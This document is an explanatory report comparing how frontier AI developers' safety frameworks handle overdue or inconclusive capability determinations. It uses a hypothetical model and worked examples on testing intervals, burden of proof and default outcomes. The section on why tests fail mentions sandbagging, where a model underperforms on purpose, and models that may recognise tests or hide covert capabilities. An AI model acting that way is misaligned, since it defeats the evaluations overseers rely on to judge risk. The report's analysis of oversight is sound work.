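# How AI developers' safety policies handle inconclusive or overdue risk decisions

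## What these policies promise and where a decision can stall

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Many have published a safety framework, a policy for severe risks such as a model helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, making large cyberattacks easier, or speeding up AI research so much that no one can supervise it. Developers give these documents different names, including Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, and Frontier Safety Framework. Typically, the developer describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to putting certain protections in place before training such a model further or releasing it.

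Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a trial version of its own later that year. Most of the others followed from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such a policy, and four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published policies as of December 2025. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

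A safety policy is easy to apply when the tests finish on schedule and their results agree. But results can be late or ambiguous, protections can take longer to build than the model did, and the person who should sign off may have doubts or may have left. The developer's obligations then depend on details of the policy's wording that usually matter little.

### The if-then structure

The central rule of a safety framework is that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of six large developers, divides this rule into two thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the model were released without extra protection. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold"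 marks the point at which a model with that ability is safe enough, with its protections, to train further or release. A developer must therefore establish both what a capable model can do and whether the protections are good enough, and it may fail to establish either.

To apply the conditional, a developer needs a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability at which it holds that a model needs stronger protection. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, one threshold is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to people with only an undergraduate science degree or similar training. The developer also needs tests, called evaluations. In biology, these include long-form questions judged against a standard set by experts, and trials of how much the model helps novices. Nobody tests the threshold itself, since that would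 mean building the weapon. The evidence is therefore always indirect, and someone has to judge whether it shows that the model has reached the threshold.

That judgement leads to a determination, the developer's formal finding on whether a model has reached a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. Safeguards are measures against a model's misuse, theft or misbehaviour, and they include security around the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Some person or body must have the authority to decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have this authority. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews risk reports and advises the leadership.

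A developer can conclude that it has met a risk threshold without relying on tests of any one model. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on "what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had published its view that its newest released model had not met that threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

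### One imaginary model, and four ways to get stuck

Suppose a developer is training a model, M, and plans to release it on 10 June. The developer's framework has only one threshold, which a model crosses if it can give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. In April, a half-trained version of M scores above an alert level on an inexpensive automated test. The developer has set that level well below the threshold to leave itself time. The full assessment begins on 1 May, with expert questioners and a laboratory trial. On 20 May the assessors report that M is over the threshold, and the developer adopts that finding as its determination.

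It now owes safeguards. Engineers install filters that detect and block questions about weapons, restrict who may use M without those filters, and tighten security around the weights. All this is running by 1 June. Outside testers then spend a week trying to get round the filters and fail. The assessors write up the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they have counted the safeguards, and judge it acceptable. On 8 June the chief executive and the safety officer read the file and approve. M goes out on the 10th. If later training makes it noticeably more able, the developer has to ask whether to assess it again. (Had M stayed well below the threshold in May, the file would have gone to the approvers without the work on safeguards.)

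Suppose the laboratory trial runs late because volunteers were hard to recruit, and the results will arrive on 1 July. On 10 June, nobody has established whether M is dangerous or safe. The developer can postpone the release, go ahead on the partial results, or decide that the trial was never essential. Assessments can also be late for a model already in use, if the policy sets an interval for repeat tests. Anthropic (2026) records a case from 2024 in which this interval was exceeded by three days.

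In another version, the trial ends on time but is inconclusive. Novices with access to M complete more of the steps than novices without it, but fewer than the experts think a real weapon would take. Some assessors believe M has crossed the threshold and others do not. Waiting may resolve a late result but not this one, because a further trial could be just as inconclusive. OpenAI was in this position with its model Astra in August 2026, when it concluded from early results that it "cannot rule out" its highest level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders may also read the evidence differently from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July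 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

A developer may also know which safeguards a model needs but not have them ready. In this case, the assessors put M over the threshold on 20 May, as before, but on 5 June a tester finds a way to phrase requests that gets past the filters most of the time. The developer might hold M back, open it to a small group of vetted users, or rely on interim measures, which are temporary protections used until the required ones are ready. Holding M back would still leave some risk, because someone may try to steal the weights and the developer's own staff may be using the model every day.

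Finally, a decision can stall for lack of approval even when the evidence is complete and the filters hold. The safety officer may have resigned without a successor, the review body may be split, or it may have advised against release while the chief executive wants to go ahead. More testing is of little use in these cases because the open question is who has the authority to decide.

One of these failures can hide another. If the assessment of M is late, nobody has yet found that M needs safeguards, so nobody will record the safeguards as unready, even if the engineers have not started on them. The approvers then receive a file with no open items, which can look like a clean result even though the assessment is unfinished.

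### The default outcome

What happens under a policy if nobody makes a determination is its default outcome. It depends on which way round the developer has written the rule. Two versions are worth setting side by side, under names of convenience:

- The trigger rule: the developer must add safeguards if it finds that the model has crossed the threshold.
- The clearance rule: the developer may release the model only if it finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards are sufficient.

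The two rules differ only when the developer has made no finding. Both require safeguards if it finds M over the threshold, and both allow release if it finds M below. Without a finding, the trigger rule's condition has not been met, so the developer does not need safeguards and may release M on 10 June. Under the clearance rule, it must delay the release.

A trigger rule can look strict and still allow a developer to release a model before anyone has decided whether it crossed a threshold. The rule may require the toughest safeguards in the industry, and the developer may have promised to halt all training if it cannot provide them, but neither provision applies until someone decides that the model has crossed the threshold. Amazon's policy uses a trigger rule. In the passage that METR reproduces, safeguards are due "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic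 moved towards a clearance rule in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its thresholds.

Developers can narrow the gap by pairing a trigger rule with a duty to test before release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, though it may skip the assessment for some low-risk releases. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of tests in nine of the twelve policies. A duty to test addresses late assessments but does much less about inconclusive ones, because a developer can run every test it promised and still have no finding.

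The clearance rule might hold back a harmless model for months for want of evidence that nobody can supply, because it is often harder to show that an ability is absent than to show that it is present. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer in a hurry may accept weaker evidence as a finding that the ability is absent, and the clearance rule would then protect little better than the trigger rule.

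Unlike a release, a training run continues until somebody stops it. If nobody has made a risk decision, training therefore goes on by default, whatever the developer's rule on release, unless the run has checkpoints at which it needs permission to continue. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It said the framework that would codify this was still in progress.

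### The documents

Seven developers' policies matter most for comparison. Anthropic appears twice below because its conduct in 2025 fell under an older and differently built version.

| Developer | Document | Version | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | In force since that date |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Lapsed on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect |
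| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 2025 | Still in use in September 2026; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | – | 28 May 2026 | Companion document on legal duties |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Successor to version 3.0 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | – | By June 2025 | On METR's list of December 2025 |
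| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | – | By June 2025 | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | – | By June 2025 | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | – | By December 2025 | On METR's list of December 2025 |

The last four entries describe the policies as of December 2025 and may be out of date, since all of these companies reserve the right to revise their policies.

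OpenAI's position is the least settled. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By 18 August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company said its models were nearing or crossing thresholds in a text that largely dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, it was still classifying Astra under the existing framework (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

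Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says that it cannot commit to acting on those recommendations by itself. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

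Many of Anthropic's firm commitments are now procedural. The main one is a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A stall under version 3.4 is therefore more likely to mean a late or noncommittal report than a missing set of controls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research institute GovAI, on balance favours candour about such constraints over commitments that a company would not keep. According to GovAI, whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

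### Six questions to put to a clause

These policies differ so much that it is easier to compare only the clause in each that governs stalled decisions, by asking six questions about it.

1. What triggers it? The trigger may be a test score, a planned release, a date or a determination. A clause that waits for a determination can lie dormant for as long as nobody makes one.

2. Who must prove what? This is the burden of proof: whether the developer needs evidence that the model is dangerous before it adds protections, or evidence that it is not before it goes ahead.

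3. Who decides? The answer can vary with the argument. Anthropic normally leaves approval of a Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it also needs the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when the case for going ahead rests largely on how little its models add to risks that other developers' models already pose.

4. By when? Some deadlines run from an event that the developer controls. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model with significantly greater risks, counted from the day it determines that it has such a model. That leaves open how long the determination itself may take.

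5. What stops meanwhile? Release, use inside the company and further training are separate activities, and a clause may halt one and leave the others running. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its "High" level and during development as well at its "Critical" level. Google requires protections against misuse to bring the risk down to an acceptable level only for release outside the company. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development.

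6. What exceptions exist? Some are narrow, such as access for a few trusted testers. The widest is the competitor clause, which lets a developer lower or drop a requirement because of what its rivals do. Anthropic, for example, would delay a highly capable model until it had a strong argument for safety if it were clearly in the lead, but only for as long as it believed that lead to be significant. The Frontier Model Forum sets out the dilemma behind such clauses: a fixed standard of acceptable risk could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a standard that moves with the rest of the industry may let the accepted level of risk creep upwards.

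## When an assessment is late

Whether an assessment is late depends on what made it due, and developers use five kinds of trigger. A new assessment may be due after a set number of months, after training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) grows by a given amount, after the model's abilities jump, before the company's own staff use the model widely, or before anyone outside the company can use it.

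All five have weaknesses. A fixed schedule doesn't adjust for how fast a model is changing, and tracking compute growth can miss improvements that engineers make after the main training run. A jump in ability is hard to notice without running the tests it should trigger. A rule tied to release never applies to a model that stays inside the company, however capable it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers one such model, called Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models.

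### Anthropic's triggers from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute grows fourfold when a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, whether the gain came from more hardware or better algorithms.

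In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the calendar interval to six months. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and similar improvements had built up. Models that qualified got a full assessment, which should "ideally" end within about a month, and the rest needed no further testing.

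Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy qualified its one-month target with the word "ideally", so Anthropic broke no rule if it missed it. A late assessment could still delay the release of a notably more capable model, because the policy worked much like a rule requiring clearance before release. For a model already in use, the policy stated no consequence for lateness. The earlier clearance did not expire, and training could continue. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had not yet set a threshold, the policy allowed tests before or after deployment, so a test done after release was not late.

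Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the interval between tests with an interval of three to six months between Risk Reports, which need not accompany new models. It also ended the company's commitment to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, and it does the same for riskier internal models. Each Risk Report must also review decisions to use such internal models since the last report. These are all duties to disclose, and the policy does not require Anthropic to stop training, withdraw a model or delay a release if a Risk Report is overdue. The outside reviewer that Anthropic commissions about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures could record the lapse.

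Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. The second followed on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It came out ten days before the six-month limit, counted from 24 February, when the policy took effect. It also came out 30 days after the end of the period it covered, the longest gap the policy allows.

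Claude Opus 5 came out after 15 July, as the online commentary *making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes, so the August report did not have to cover it. A model released on 16 July does not have to appear in a Risk Report until 14 February 2027, seven months later, unless Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than its predecessors and publishes a separate analysis. It would still have a system card, the report on tests and safeguards published with a new model. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance in July 2026 so that it could write more thorough reports without adding recent events at short notice. thezvi objects that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite a while.

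Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. While the pause lasts, few releases will trigger an analysis, so outsiders will depend on scheduled deadlines and on Anthropic's own findings about its internal models.

### Safety margins between tests

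Tests take time, and a model can keep improving while they run. A developer can allow for this by leaving a safety margin between the level of ability that triggers action and the level it believes to be dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger action when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

Suppose the dangerous level is six times the alarm level. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below the alarm level. By the next test, after a fourfold increase, it is just under four times the alarm level, which leaves a factor of about 6/4 = 1.5 before the dangerous level. If growth is steady and a fourfold increase takes three months, a further factor of 1.5 takes about 27 days, since ln 1.5 / ln 4 is roughly 0.29 of the interval. If training continues, the assessors have to finish and the company has to act within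 that time. If the assessment alone takes longer, the model could already be past the dangerous level when the result arrives.

This reasoning works only if the tests can show where the alarm level is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold margin. It could not confidently predict margins with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the sixfold figure from its policy that month. Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next round. A model also had to be unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could shorten the next stretch of training.

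Google DeepMind has not published a number for its margin either. Its "alert thresholds" flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that the margin looks too thin, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also adjust a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. That can be a sensible correction of an alert that came too early, but outsiders who cannot see the results cannot distinguish it from a gradual loss of the margin.

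A margin also depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly. In 2024, Anthropic thought the lack of a firm margin posed minimal risk because capabilities were growing more smoothly with scale than they might in future. By August 2026, it was listing as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Even if tests are done on time, a sudden change between two of them could take a model past the whole margin.

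### Monthly updates under a six-month interval

Suppose assessors cleared the imaginary model M on 1 January, and the developer then trained it further on the first of every month. Each update makes M perform as though it had 25% more training compute, so after *n* updates its effective compute has grown by a factor of 1.25ⁿ. The policy calls for a new assessment after six months, and an assessment normally takes one month.

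| Date | Growth since the last tested version | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1.00 | Assessors clear M |
| 1 April | 1.95 | A three-month interval would end here |
| 1 July | 3.81 | The six-month interval ends and an assessment begins |
| 1 August | 4.77 | The assessment should finish |
| 1 October | 7.45 | The assessment finishes, two months late |

By 1 July people are using a model with 3.81 times the effective compute of the one the assessors cleared, and the developer has broken no rule. Growth compounds, so doubling the interval from three months to six squares the three-month factor of 1.95. By 1 October M's growth has exceeded even a sixfold margin. The result that arrives that day is for the 1 July version, and M has grown by another factor of 1.95 since then.

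The speed of improvement can matter more than the delay. If each update increased M by 50%, M would have grown 11.4-fold by 1 July even with every assessment on time. The developer may not know which rate applies. Anthropic counted this kind of improvement in calendar months because it had no metric for estimating the effect more precisely.

### Tests tied to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no fixed interval between tests. Every covered model must go through automated tests before deployment, so if the tests are late, the deployment has to wait. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can then ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. The rule covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as AI agents that represent a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. It also covers an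 existing model if the conditions of its use change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example because OpenAI publishes the weights.

M's monthly updates would be a harder case. OpenAI's policy requires testing an update if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks aren't addressed in an existing safeguards report, such as an incremental update with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Someone has to notice that increase before the requirement applies. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination, which limits the harm from a late finding.

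Google is more specific about later versions. After a post-training run, it checks various versions of the model for a material change in capability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It does a full assessment only if the model has materially improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff compare the new version with the last one that was fully assessed, so the gains from M's monthly updates would add up. But Google sets no limit on how long a model can go without another full assessment.

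While an assessment is outstanding, the consequences depend on what the developer wants to do with the model:

| Policy | New release | Model already in use | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Stop, if the model is notably more capable | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Disclosure, if Anthropic finds the model significantly more capable | Disclosure in the next Risk Report | Nothing |
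| OpenAI, version 2 | Stop, if the framework covers the model | Nothing, unless the conditions of use change | Nothing automatic, though OpenAI may choose a checkpoint for testing |
| Google, version 3.1 | Stop for a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk releases; for later versions, a judgement on whether to reassess | Nothing | Nothing |

### Late tests and late publications

A developer whose test is late does not know what the model can do. If only the publication is late, the developer can act on the result, but outsiders cannot check its decision. Anthropic, for example, had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the external version of the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, after the model's system card, so readers had to wait for the fuller argument. That sequence does not suggest that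 the assessment itself was late.

Outsiders usually see only the publication. OpenAI promises to release results for major deployments but gives no date, so if a model goes out without them, nobody outside can tell whether OpenAI skipped the tests or is slow to publish. Anthropic's current policy has the opposite weakness. Anyone can check whether a Risk Report is on time, but the tests behind it have no deadlines of their own, and a punctual report may rest on old results. (Anthropic deals with statutory reporting duties in separate documents.)

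Regular publication does not guarantee prompt disclosure either. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web. Eleven months is almost twice the longest interval permitted between reports.

### The three-day delay and the case for flexible dates

In the 2024 case, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. At M's rate of improvement, three days would add about 2% to effective compute. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to refine their elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and that this had improved the evaluations. It considered the risk minimal, which is plausible judging only by the length of the delay.

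A more serious shortcoming on the same list was that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Without these, a test may understate what a model can do, even if it finishes on time.

The main argument for flexible dates is that assessors who run out of time are likely to underestimate a model's abilities, and the developer may then clear a model that needed a closer look. Even careful tests underestimate abilities to some extent, and OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may get out of a model in real use. Anthropic found that its three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods, so it clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months.

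Three months is a long extension for an assessment that overran by three days, and the extra time helps less if the model keeps changing. In M's case, the assessors would produce a better test of a version that users had already stopped using. Flexible dates also give outsiders less to rely on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of version 3.0 and says the change from version 2.2 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

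A developer could freeze updates when the interval ends, which would give its assessors more time without letting untested changes accumulate. M would then stay at the version of 1 July, with a growth factor of 3.81, until the assessors finished. The developer would bear the commercial cost of the wait, so it would have a reason to start the next assessment earlier. A cheaper option is to run quick automated tests on fixed dates and keep a flexible schedule only for the deeper work. OpenAI already has both kinds of test, but it schedules the quick ones by deployment instead of by date.

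## When a capability result is inconclusive: who has to prove what

More time may not help if the evidence is ambiguous. M's laboratory trial finished on schedule, and the assessors still disagreed. What the developer must do then depends on the burden of proof. If the policy requires evidence that M is dangerous, M goes ahead. If it requires a rule-out, meaning a finding that the evidence is strong enough to show M has not reached the threshold, M needs safeguards.

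### Why tests fail to settle the question

Many tests become less informative as models improve. A written biology test can show that a weak model lacks knowledge needed to make a weapon. Once models pass the test, it can no longer show this, and assessors call it saturated. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. Anthropic described this as a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either.

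OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar asymmetry, in which failing some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. Similarly, someone who fails a chemistry exam probably cannot run a chemical plant, but someone who passes may not be able to either.

Trials with human participants test the risk more directly, because they measure what novices manage to do in a laboratory. But they are slow, and with few participants the estimate is imprecise. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and still found the evidence ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

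Weak elicitation is another problem, because a low score then partly reflects the assessors' lack of effort or skill. Anthropic's March 2025 policy required it to assume that attackers might get round a model's filters or steal its weights, so it tested models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. It also had to consider what attackers could add through further training, expert prompting and scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolding available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may find better techniques later.

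A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does, OpenAI's framework calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. The framework does not explain how to calculate that bound. In August 2026, Anthropic listed two related limitations of its misalignment assessment: its models might have stronger covert capabilities and might recognise tests more often than it believed.

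Weak elicitation and sandbagging make a model look less capable than it is, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A high score on a quick test can overstate a model's capability, since answering questions about a procedure is easier than carrying it out.

### When the threshold is hard to measure

Even a precise measurement would leave doubt if the threshold were unclear. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, models meet the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even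 greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9²).

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that scores on a capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The interval includes 2. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 37% when the distribution is centred on 1.9, and about 56% when it is centred on 2.05, the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale. METR's baseline may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy, so neither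 percentage is the probability that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

Other measures give very different numbers. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But Anthropic points out that doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. METR was more confident about the cause, attributing most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

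Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes cases where progress is much faster than it would be without AI but overall progress is steady or slowing. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the definition covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, it allowed the company's November determination. Zinner notes that an earlier amendment to the same filing said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

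### Anthropic's duty to rule out danger

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below its thresholds before it could keep the existing safeguards. Its original policy had relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic gave up that approach because such tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

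The version of March 2025 set out what Anthropic had to show:

- a compelling case that it had identified the main ways in which someone could use the model to cause catastrophic harm, and had left no substantial risk untested
- strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, with a check that the results did not come from flaws in the tests
- a demonstration that researchers with resources like those of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results from the model
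- the informal forecasts of how scores would improve before the next round.

If Anthropic could not show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The clause therefore required precautionary classification, which means treating a model as over a threshold because the developer cannot rule it out. Anthropic would move the model to the stricter ASL-3 safeguards (the next of its graded AI Safety Levels) and check whether it also needed the level above that. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even while models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Version 2.2 kept the clause and, according to Anthropic, changed only a footnote on which insiders the security standard had to cover.

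For M, the assessors' disagreement would have been enough. M would have needed safeguards in June without anyone finding that it was dangerous.

The wording used "unlikely", "compelling" and "strong" rather than probabilities, so two careful assessors could apply the same clause to the same results and disagree about whether Anthropic had made its case.

The follow-up check was a bigger problem. To rely on ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the next set of thresholds. If that assessment was also inconclusive, the company had to treat the model as needing ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified. If it could not show that it had them, it had to restrict deployment and further training. Two inconclusive results in a row could therefore have forced Anthropic to restrict a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous at either level.

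### What version 3 puts in its place

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no clause that treats a model as over the threshold if it hasn't been cleared. On this point, Anthropic only has to discuss in its Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It can therefore comply by writing that it does not know, as long as it explains its reasoning.

Anthropic now places the burden of proving safety on developers mainly through its recommendations for the industry, which bind the company only in narrow cases that depend on its competitors. Under these recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" at each threshold that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

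Another inconclusive biology test would change little, because Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known biological and chemical weapons. An inconclusive result matters more for automated AI research. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if it concludes that a model covered by the report has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. An inconclusive result does not trigger this requirement, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for a review.

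Anthropic attributed the change partly to its experience with thresholds, which it had found "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

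That is a good reason to doubt precautionary classifications as a public alarm, but a much weaker argument against using them to decide on safeguards. Anthropic says it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, and that the policy pushed it to develop better ones. Its stronger argument concerns the higher levels, where one company might be unable to provide the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged, which would make a duty to assume the worst much harder to keep. It cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

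Anthropic replaced the whole structure, although it could have kept the old clause for the thresholds where it already had workable safeguards and dropped it only for the rest.

### OpenAI's three possible findings

Each automated test under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an "indicative threshold". This is a score that OpenAI has decided in advance would mean that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with all the other available evidence, including how reliable the tests are. OpenAI lists three possible next steps for the group:

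- it can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards
- if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed and recommend no further action
- it can ask for deeper research.

The framework sets no time limit on the deeper research and no default outcome while it continues. If M scores above its indicative threshold and the group asks for a laboratory study that proves inconclusive, the group can ask for another. The framework requires safeguards before release for systems that "reach High capability", but nobody has found that M has reached it. OpenAI starts work on safeguards early, so they may well be ready by then, but the framework does not expressly require OpenAI to delay release until the research ends.

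OpenAI's caution about individual tests is also in tension with a finding that a model has not crossed a capability threshold. If a test result is only a lower bound on capability, a score below the indicative threshold cannot rule out danger by itself. A low enough indicative threshold would leave a margin for capability the test missed, but outsiders need to know the size of that margin to judge whether clearing the model was justified.

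OpenAI's governance framework comes closer to requiring the developer to show that a model is safe. Residual risk must be within acceptable levels before release, with appropriate safety margins. OpenAI must also document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. An inconclusive trial for M would leave a gap in that justification.

In the same document, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. It gives this as an example of applying safety margins "out of an abundance of caution". It does not commit to doing the same again, so it could decide a similar case differently without breaking its framework, provided it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

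### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous capability levels it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Showing that a model has reached an alert threshold is easier than showing that it has reached a CCL, so those who want a closer look have less to prove. The alert doesn't settle who must prove whether the model has reached the CCL, and Google still has to judge how close the model is and what the risk requires.

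Meta's 2025 framework ties its most serious threshold to whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. This is hard to show, and an ambiguous trial would probably not show it. xAI's 2025 framework sets numerical limits on particular tests, including a requirement that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Numerical limits make it easier to tell whether a model passed, but they leave doubt about the danger if the test measures it poorly.

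| Policy | What the developer has to establish | What follows from an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic treats the model as over the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Its own view of the thresholds and the risk, with reasons | Anthropic discusses the uncertainty in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Whether the model has crossed, on all the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research, with no deadline or default |
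| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The residual risk is acceptable, with a margin | OpenAI may treat the model as over the threshold, as it has done before |
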